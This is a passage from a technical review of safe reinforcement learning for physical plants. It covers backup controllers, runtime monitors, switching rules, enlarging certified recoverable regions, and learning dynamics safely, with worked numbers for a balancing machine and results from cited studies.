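The policies in the third row docked, but the last column shows how much they relied on the backup. It overrode them in most steps, and without it they broke the speed limits about two-thirds of the time. The penalty removed nearly all of these overrides without reducing the number of successful dockings.

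Recording the backup's action failed completely here, as it did in almost all the PPO experiments. PPO's updates assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, but the backup chose some of them. Soft actor-critic, the other algorithm in the study, can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose, and it did well on the pendulum when the backup's actions were recorded. On the docking tasks, hardly any of its policies succeeded, whatever was recorded, so those runs provide little evidence about the backup.

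Some policies came to depend on the backup. With a different monitor, which simulates the backup's path instead of checking a precomputed region, policies trained without a penalty docked in 92 per cent of tests with the backup on and 34 per cent with it off. Policies trained with a penalty docked in 73 and 46 per cent. In the three-dimensional task, penalised policies showed no such drop. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a penalty makes dependence less likely but doesn't rule it out, and that the outcome varies with the random seed.

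They found that training without a backup, but with a penalty for violations, produced good policies most consistently. That option isn't available on a machine that a violation would break. Their second choice was a backup with a penalty for overrides. They also found that switching led to better final policies than filtering. They suggest this is because a switch doesn't intervene until the last moment, so the learner collects more varied data. A wide delay margin reduces this benefit by making the switch act sooner.

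When earlier comparisons were rerun with the same starting conditions and equally careful tuning for both sides, almost all the reported advantages of safe methods disappeared. This is a reason to be cautious about any result in this field.

More recent work supports training with the override in place. On a car-driving task, a policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with their filter scored 19.2, compared with 9.0 for a policy trained without the filter and given it afterwards. They recorded the learner's own proposed actions and used no penalty, which suits a policy that will always run with its filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next control update, with longer waits counting as better. Removing both the override and its penalty from training shortened the average wait from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on a cart-pole and from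 0.28 to 0.22 seconds on a quadrotor. Because both were removed together, it is unclear which of them helped.

Dependence on the backup matters less for a policy that keeps learning on a real machine, because the backup stays in service. The safety guarantee is the same whether or not the policy depends on the backup. But if it does, the backup provides much of the control, and the plant performs little better than it would with the backup alone.

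### Retraining and handing control back

The 2019 Neural Simplex design keeps training the learner on simulated outcomes while the backup is in control. Phan and colleagues tested it on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles.

After 5 million steps of initial training, they ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The backup took over in 456 of these runs, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points:

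| Updates during takeovers | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than continuing the initial training for another 3 million steps. The backup takes over where the policy makes mistakes, so the updates concentrate on the states where the policy has the most to learn. A second simulation used an artificial pancreas that started with a deliberately undertrained network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

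This reduces the data lost to the margin, since the learner gets some information about actions it isn't allowed to try. But that information comes from the model, so if the model is wrong near the edge of the region, the network learns the same error.

The rule for handing control back also limits the learner. To avoid chattering, the rover's backup keeps control until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, although the learner may otherwise drive at full speed as close as about 0.41 metres.

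On the balancing machine with one step of delay, suppose the backup takes over at a lean of 3.5 degrees. With no model error, a full push brings the machine back inside the 3.09-degree limit in three steps. To give the learner at least two steps before another takeover, the backup must keep control until the lean is below 1.51 degrees, which takes nine steps. This makes takeovers fewer but three times as long.

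### Choosing the switching rule by optimisation

Designers could also optimise a monitor directly for a low intervention rate. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) optimises the switching rule, which picks either the untrusted controller or the backup at each step. The rule receives a reward whenever it picks the untrusted controller and a large penalty if the plant becomes unsafe.

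The penalty has to outweigh everything a run could earn. For a plant with n states, a largest reward of r_max per step and a discount factor γ, they prove that a penalty of

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

is enough. If the best rule under this scoring has a total of zero or more, it never enters an unsafe state. In the experiments they replaced n by the number of steps in a run. For the aircraft, with γ = 0.995, 400 steps and a reward of 1 per step, the penalty comes to about 1,500.

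The table compares the trained rule with one based on reachability, which computes where the untrusted controller could take the plant and switches if any of those states is unsafe. It gives the share of time the untrusted controller was in charge, over one to three sets of starting conditions.

| Task | Trained rule | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 54–72% | 12–19% |
| Vehicle following a leader in a plane | 48–53% | 20–36% |
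| The same with an obstacle | 49–54% | 76–78% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 86–89% | 65–66% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 47% | 54% |

The trained rule gave the untrusted controller much more time in three tasks and less in the other two. In those two, Miller and colleagues say, training found a safe rule but not the best one. The safety proof covers only the best rule, so the evidence that the trained rules are safe comes from tests. None failed in 100 random scenarios per task, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent.

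They also show that switching at the edge of the recoverable region can be needlessly strict. Suppose the untrusted controller always takes the plant into a state where the backup would fail and brings it back one step later. Running this controller all the time is safe, but a monitor based on the recoverable region would never let it start.

This example requires an untrusted controller whose behaviour is fixed and known. A learning policy might bring the plant back before an update and fail to do so after it. The optimised rule therefore suits a controller that has finished training. During learning, a guarantee that covers any policy requires the stricter rule.

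A low intervention rate doesn't always mean good performance, either. In the aircraft task, a rule trained to maximise use of the untrusted controller used it 89 per cent of the time and kept an average distance of 391 from the leader. A rule trained to stay near its place in the formation used it only 60 per cent of the time and kept about the same average distance, 388.

### The 900 cart-pole runs

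An earlier study, *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021), seems to suggest that staying safe reduces a learner's performance very little. The algorithm it tested had to swing a pole upright on a cart without knowing the masses, the pole's length or the friction. It also had to keep the cart on a limited stretch of track and could not restart after a mistake. At each step, the algorithm chose a model that fitted all the data so far and applied a controller designed for that model.

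Ho and colleagues ran 900 combinations of unknown parameters and compared the learner with an ideal controller that knew the true values. After 12 seconds, the learner had finished in 80 per cent of runs and the ideal controller in 99 per cent. After 30 seconds the figures were 95 and 100 per cent, and by 50 seconds both had finished every run. They describe the learner as only marginally slower.

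Both controllers used the same type of control barrier function to respect the safety limits. Any delay caused by those limits also affected the ideal controller, so the comparison mainly measures the delay caused by not knowing the model. Measuring the delay caused by the safety limits would require a third set of runs without them.

These results therefore do not conflict with the aircraft results. Miller and colleagues measured how long a controller stayed in charge under different switching rules, whereas Ho and colleagues measured how long a task took under one set of safety limits. A strict rule can greatly reduce a controller's time in charge on one task and delay the learner by only a few seconds on another.

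### Which improvement buys the most room

Engineers who want to give the learner more room can shorten the response time, strengthen the backup or reduce the error bound. For the balancing machine, the delay calculation can include all three. If b is the backup's strongest push, l the learner's strongest push, W the error bound and k the number of steps of delay, the exploration limit is

c_k = 10(b + l)/1.1ᵏ − 10(l + W).

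With b = l = 0.5, W = 0.1 and k = 3, the limit is 1.51 degrees. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Exploration limit |
|---|---|
| None | 1.51° |
| Halve the error bound, to 0.05 | 2.01° |
| Motor 20% stronger, for learner and backup | 2.02° |
| Restrict the learner to half force | 2.13° |
| Motor 20% stronger, for the backup only | 2.26° |
| Remove one step of delay | 2.26° |

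Removing one step of delay has the same effect as reserving 20 per cent more force for the backup. Removing the delay is probably easier here, since the machine's 220-millisecond delay only just extends into a third step. Letting the learner use the stronger motor as well loses some of the gain, because the learner can then do more damage before the backup acts. Restricting the learner to half force needs no new hardware and lets it visit more states, but removes half its actions in each state.

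The state prediction described earlier gives a larger gain and requires only software. With the same delay and motor, the limit on the predicted lean is 3.67 degrees. State prediction is the first thing to try on a plant whose delay is well known.

The certificate can also be the main limit on the learner's room to explore. The linear backup −0.6x is certified for 0.83 degrees, which leaves the learner 0.21 degrees after one step of delay and nothing after two. In that case, a better proof for the same backup would give the learner more room than any new hardware.

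The ranking depends on which problem is largest. If the balancing machine's error bound were 0.2, halving it would add 1 degree, more than removing a step of delay would. The effect is stronger for the car. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, with half a second of delay, it needs 39 metres to stop in the worst case, and halving the delay shortens that by about 7 metres. If the error bound has to include ice, the car needs about 220 metres. Halving the delay then shortens the distance by only 10 metres, whereas ruling out ice shortens it by about 180.

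Narrowing the bound this way requires knowing the actual conditions, which the plant can sometimes measure as it runs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a simulated train whose shield estimates the slope of the track during the journey. A better estimate shortens the braking distance the shield must allow for, so the learner can brake later than it could with a fixed bound.

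## Enlarging the region during operation

An offline certificate leaves out some states from which the backup could recover the plant, because its proofs use simple shapes and the search for them is limited. It leaves out more because its error bound has to cover everything the engineers didn't know before the first run. Both losses can be reduced while the plant runs, because a computer can prove more states recoverable under the same error bound and measurements can justify a smaller bound.

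### Proofs on demand

Maderbacher and colleagues start from a small region that they prove offline and extend it wherever the untrusted controller tries to go. In each control cycle, the software works as follows:

1. It computes every state that the proposed action could lead to by the end of the cycle. If all of them lie in the region, the action goes ahead.
2. If some lie outside, it widens this set of states a little in every direction, so that a successful proof also covers the neighbouring states.
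3. From the widened set, it computes where the backup could take the plant, one cycle at a time.
4. If every path ends in the region, or in states that the same calculation has already covered, and none touches an unsafe state, the new states join the region.
5. If a path touches an unsafe state, or the calculation reaches its limit on cycles, the region stays as it was and the backup acts.

Suppose the balancing machine's backup is −0.6x, limited to ±0.5, and the engineers have only the linear certificate, which covers leans up to 0.83 degrees. At a lean of 0.8 degrees, the learner proposes a full outward push, which would take the machine to between 1.28 and 1.48 degrees. The software widens this range to 1.23 to 1.53 degrees and predicts the leans that would follow under the backup. The predicted lean is between 0.75 and 1.28 degrees after one step, between 0.28 and 1.01 after two, and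 at most 0.71 after three, which is within the certified range. All of these leans therefore join the region, which now extends to 1.53 degrees on that side.

The enlarged region is still invariant because the backup takes every new state either back into the old region or around a loop of new states. Proofs take longer near the edge, where the backup moves the state back slowly. With a limit of 20 steps, the extension stops at a lean of about 3.53 degrees, the same lean from which a 20-step plan can start in predictive certification.

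Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car driving around two Formula One tracks, Spielberg and Silverstone. Most of the proofs came in the first lap, and the number then settled at about 40 per lap because the car never repeated its path exactly. Over 15,000 cycles with no initial region, the smallest widening they tried led to 2,945 extensions and 123 uses of the backup. Widening four times as much led to 803 extensions but 268 uses of the backup, because more of the proofs failed.

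These results come from a very simple car model, a point that can change its speed instantly. Its backup steers to the centre line and stops. Because the model has no braking distance, this backup is much easier to prove safe than it would be on a real track.

Sometimes the proof fails because the backup does the wrong thing in the new state. The software can search for a patch, a short sequence of actions that brings the plant back into the region, and add it to the backup. On the balancing machine, the search could find that full force works past 0.83 degrees. The search is slow (ten simulated laps with repair took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone), so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment.

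### Regions assembled from stored profiles

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* does the slow proofs offline and only combines their results at run time. If the balancing machine sometimes carries the bag, a single certificate has to cover both cases, so its region can only extend to 2.7 degrees. If the engineers store a region for each case, the machine can use the full 4 degrees when a monitor detects that there is no bag.

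The researchers applied this to a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of a path whose curvature varies. For each range of curvature, they divided the possible states (sideways distance from the path and heading error) into small cells and kept those from which the backup provably returns the robot to a central region without exceeding the 1-metre limit. This took about 100 minutes of computation per backup. At run time, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during a recovery and uses only the cells that are safe for all of them.

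The robot has two backups. One drives at 1 metre per second and recovers from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 metres per second. The monitor accepts an action if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. In simulations with a perfect model, the researchers injected a fault that reversed the steering. The robot stayed within the limit in every run, although the monitor predicted only one control period, 50 milliseconds, ahead. Takeovers happened on average 0.44 metres from the path with both backups available, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one or the other.

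Looking one period ahead was far from sufficient on the real robot. The table totals the published results for circular paths of three curvatures, with each backup alone and with both together.

| Periods predicted | Time ahead | Takeovers | Limit broken | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

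The certificate assumes that the robot takes up a new speed and turning rate at once. The real robot has slipping wheels, slow actuators and limited acceleration, so its model error was outside what the proof allowed for. The monitor looks 15 periods ahead and accepts an action only if the backup could still recover after the robot had followed that action for 0.75 seconds, which works like a delay margin. The researchers found the 15-period figure by testing. There were no violations in 70 takeovers, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 4 per cent. They propose including the missing effects in the offline proofs so that the figure can be calculated instead of tuned.

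All three failures at 10 periods occurred with both backups in use, when the monitor switched directly to the faster one. The two-backup arrangement, which gave the learner the most room to explore in simulation, was therefore the first to fail on the real robot.

In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot round an urban course, with the monitor looking 12 periods ahead. Over three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres from the path, and the backup took over about once per run, for at most about a second.

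The method also requires an estimate of the curvature of the path ahead. Estimating it from a long stretch of path can hide a sharp bend, which is dangerous, while using a short stretch lets sensor noise cause false alarms. The real-robot experiments used the long stretch.

### When the proof causes the delay

The extra computation needed to enlarge the recoverable region can delay the monitor enough to cancel the gain. On the balancing machine, extending the region from 3 to 3.9 degrees does not raise the exploration limit if it makes the monitor one step slower, because the added delay lowers the limit by as much as the extension raises it.

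On a desktop computer, Maderbacher and colleagues needed about 10 milliseconds to check an action against the region and up to a second to produce a new proof. A second is ten time steps for the balancing machine, and according to the delay calculation, no lean is safe for the learner after six. The learner therefore can't keep control of the machine while it waits for a proof that takes a second.

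A proof can still be useful if it finishes too late for the current attempt. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that a system without enough computing power should switch to the backup, store the state in question and do the proof later, either in parallel or offline. The learner loses that attempt, but it can use the newly proven states in all later attempts, because a state proven recoverable stays recoverable as long as the error bound holds.

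Stored profiles avoid most of this problem. Over 81,749 decisions, the delivery robot's monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case is well within a 50-millisecond period, but it is about 150 times the average, and the researchers say they still need to find out why.

### What a smaller error bound is worth

Only a smaller error bound can extend the balancing machine's recoverable region past its current limit of 4 degrees; more computation can't. If measurements justify halving the bound from 0.1 to 0.05, the region extends to 4.5 degrees, and the exploration limit with one step of delay rises from 3.09 to 3.59 degrees.

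Learning can remove only the repeatable part of the error. If the machine always drifts 0.05 degrees further than the model predicts at a certain lean, the learner can add that drift to the model. But if random gusts move the machine by up to 0.05 degrees either way, the error bound has to include that movement however much data the learner collects.

An update is sound only if the new bound also holds on the states that it adds, and this is where mistakes are easy, because the learner hasn't been there yet. Suppose the engineers have established a bound of 0.03 for leans up to 3.09 degrees. Using it everywhere would put the edge at 4.7 degrees, but nothing they have measured says anything about a lean of 4.7. Suppose they also know that the error changes by at most 0.02 per degree of lean. At a lean of c, the error is then at most

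0.03 + 0.02 × (c − 3.09),

and the backup can hold the machine out to 4.43 degrees. The region between 4.43 and 4.7 degrees has to wait for measurements from further out.

If the new bound lies inside the old one, the old proof already covers every error the new bound allows. The monitor can therefore keep using the old region until the new proof is complete, however long that takes. If a measurement violates the old bound, for example because someone has hung a bag on the machine, the old region is no longer certified and the monitor must stop relying on it immediately.

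A larger ellipsoidal region doesn't always contain the old one. An ellipse that reaches 4 degrees in lean and 2 degrees per second in rate has a smaller area than one that reaches 5 degrees and 1.73 degrees per second, but an upright machine turning at 1.9 degrees per second is inside the smaller ellipse and outside the larger one. If the monitor replaced the smaller ellipse with the larger one at that moment, it would lose its guarantee. It can instead keep both ellipses, each with its own backup.

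### Learning the dynamics to a set tolerance

A learner that stays near upright may never collect the data that an update needs. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) therefore drive the plant to informative states. They prove that their method can learn the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time, without resets, while keeping the plant safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

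The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit all the Gaussian-process intervals computed so far, so the set can only shrink. Each round, it looks for a plan that, under every remaining model, respects the safety limits and ends in a known safe set. Under at least one of these models, the plan must also pass through a state and action where the remaining uncertainty is at least ε_d.

The plant then follows the plan, but it may not arrive at the uncertain state, because the model that predicted this may be wrong. If the plant ends up far from the prediction, it must have passed through another place where the model was inaccurate, and the measurements from there are informative too. Either way, the plant collects at least one measurement where the uncertainty was no lower than a smaller threshold, ε_c. Each such measurement reduces the uncertainty, so eventually the plant can't safely reach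 any more uncertain places, and the algorithm stops.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The dynamics belong to the kernel's family of functions, with a known limit on the norm.
- The noise stays within a known bound.
- The dynamics, the policies and the uncertainty estimate all have Lipschitz constants.
- The plant starts in a known safe set that a known controller never lets it leave, and that set may grow during learning but never shrink.
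- The plant can move between any two states of that set within a fixed time.

When the algorithm stops, its set of provably safe plans effectively includes every plan that is safe on the real plant with a margin of ε, provided that a continuous series of safe plans leads to it. If the only way to a second safe area is through an unsafe one, the algorithm will never find it. Halving ε_c at least quadruples the worst-case number of rounds. A lower bound in the same paper implies that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth.

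Noise limits the tolerance more than one might expect. The two thresholds are related by

ε_d = ε_c + L_w × S × (ε_c + η),

where η is the noise bound, L_w limits how fast the uncertainty changes with the state, and S is the sum of (L + L_w)^k for k from 0 to one less than the number of steps in a plan. L is the Lipschitz constant of the plant under its policy. Take L = 1.1, L_w = 0.1, η = 0.05 and ε_c = 0.01 for the balancing machine. With three-step plans, ε_d is about 0.03, which leaves a model uncertainty of about 0.016 degrees either way. With ten-step plans, it is about 0.17, or 0.083 degrees either way. Adding the noise gives a total error of 0.133 degrees, which is worse than the bound of 0.1 that the engineers started with. The learner may do much better in practice, but on an unstable plant the guarantee weakens quickly as plans get longer.

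Learning the whole model is also wasteful if the task needs only part of it. A second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the best reward that any remaining model allows with the reward it can already guarantee, and stops exploring once the two are close. Its proof also assumes that the model is already accurate inside the safe set. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone and a simulated racing car, each following a reference path. They measured each vehicle's total deviation from the path taken by a controller that knew the exact model. In both tasks, this deviation was about ten times smaller with SageDynX than with a controller that never learned or with one that explored before pursuing the task.

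Computing one sequence of actions for the car took an average of 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card. The theory assumes that this computation takes no time, so a real car would also need a margin for the delay.

### Where expansion stops

A larger region lets the learner collect more data, which improve the model and allow the region to grow further. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study where this process ends. Their feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs, like the exploration region but without a delay margin. Their uncertain model lists the possible next states for each pair.

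Their algorithm alternates between computing the largest feasible zone under the current model and exploring that zone completely to remove every possibility that the data contradict. Inside the zone, only the observed next state remains for each state and action. Outside, the algorithm removes any next state that would require the dynamics to change faster than the Lipschitz constant allows. The zone never shrinks, for the same reason that the old region stayed valid above. When neither the zone nor the model changes any more, they are in equilibrium, and safe exploration can go no further without stronger assumptions.

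The zone reached at equilibrium can be much smaller than the largest zone that would be safe under the true dynamics. The table shows how much of that largest zone the algorithm reached in simulation. The double integrator is an object on a line that speeds up or slows down when pushed, and the unicycle is a vehicle that steers around an obstacle at constant speed.

| Plant | Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds | Share of the largest zone |
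|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 9% |
| Unicycle | 3.00 | 10 | 96% |

Overestimating the double integrator's constant by 16 per cent stopped exploration almost at once. The abrupt change at exactly 2 probably comes from the grid. States and actions are whole numbers in this example, so the nearest unexplored pair is one unit from the data. A constant of 1.9 rules out next states two units from the observed one, while a constant of 2 allows them. In a real plant, the room to explore would probably shrink more gradually.

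The starting knowledge matters just as much. By default, the double integrator's model was exact within two units of rest. When Yang and colleagues reduced this to one unit, the algorithm reached less than half a per cent of the zone. For the pendulum, they can't tell how much of the missing 48 per cent is out of reach. Removing every contradicted possibility would require solving a problem with no known efficient method, so their algorithm removes only those that fail a simpler test.

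One recommendation for engineers who don't know the Lipschitz constant is to start with a high estimate and lower it until the algorithm gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. This is risky because a large exploration region could mean that the estimate is accurate or that it is too low, which would void the safety guarantee. The constant should come from physics or separate tests, even if the resulting region is disappointingly small.

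Prajapat and colleagues draw a seemingly more optimistic conclusion from a theorem about a different question. They compare the learner only with plans that it can reach through other safe plans and that keep a margin from the limits. They also assume a known norm bound, which can let the learner generalize further from its data than a Lipschitz constant does. Yang and colleagues compare the learner with everything that is safe under the true dynamics. Their experiments use noise-free plants with grids small enough for the learner to try every allowed action in every state. Doubling the resolution of two state variables and one action multiplies the worst-case computation by at least 512.

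### Exploring without a backup

All the methods so far need a controller that is known to be safe somewhere. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. Its method starts with a safety filter and a Gaussian-process model that may contain no information about the plant, not even which way its actuators push. With so much uncertainty, the filter often cannot certify any action as safe. The method then experiments to learn about the plant, where other designs would switch to the backup controller.

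For each action, the model gives a lowest and a highest plausible rate of change for the barrier function h. The filter works normally as long as at least one action passes it at the lowest plausible rate. When none does, the controller applies the action with the highest plausible rate, the one that might move the plant away from danger fastest. If this doesn't make the plant safer, the controller uses the measurement to correct the model and tries again. The filter keeps a reserve margin during normal operation so that the plant is still some distance from danger when the controller starts trying these actions.

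The controller needs no model, but the engineers still need to know a good deal:

- They need a valid barrier function, for which some available action always satisfies the safety condition with a margin ε to spare.
- They need an upper limit on how fast the state can change.
- The dynamics must be smooth in the sense used earlier, with a known limit on their norm for the chosen kernel.
- The plant must start far enough inside the safe set.

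The first requirement contains much of what a backup would have provided. For the balancing machine, h = 6 − |x| doesn't meet this requirement past 4 degrees. Choosing a barrier function that does meet it requires knowing roughly how strong the motor is and how fast the machine falls. An earlier version, *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), suggests getting the margin by choosing a safe set whose edge the plant can overstep slightly without catastrophe.

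The controller also has to learn faster than the plant can reach the edge. If it may need up to N measurements, the time between them must satisfy

Δt < ε / (L_α × L_h × v × N),

where v is the plant's highest speed, L_h limits how fast h changes with the state, and L_α does the same for the function that sets how quickly h may fall. (The 2025 paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its explanation calls for frequent sampling, which requires a short interval.) Suppose the balancing machine can move at 10 degrees per second, L_α and L_h are both 1, ε is 1 degree per second, and the controller needs 100 measurements. It then has to measure, learn and act at least 1,000 times a second.

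Capone and colleagues showed individual runs with 100,000 measurements a second. A simulated car with cruise control needed about six seconds before its filter could work without further experiments, a simulated quadrotor needed about two, and neither left its safe set. The quadrotor's thrust limit was 15,000, which would be about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is metres per second squared, so it could get out of danger far more easily than a real aircraft. In further tests with 100 starting points each, some runs failed at lower sampling rates, though fewer than when the controller experimented with random actions.

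Delay can break the guarantee, because the theorem does not account for it. In the balancing example, all 100 measurements have to fit into 0.1 seconds. Each experiment depends on the result of the one before, so the delays add up. A one-millisecond delay on top of the one-millisecond sampling interval would double the total to 0.2 seconds, and the machine could reach the edge before the controller had learned enough. The machine's actual response time is 220 milliseconds, so the 0.1 seconds would be over before the first experiment took effect. The Gaussian-process update also takes longer as data accumulate, unless the engineers limit how much data the model keeps.

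Engineers who have any usable backup should therefore keep it. Exploring without one makes more sense when nobody knows the actuators' effects well enough to design a backup, and when the plant is slow enough and the electronics fast enough to take thousands of measurements before anything can go wrong.
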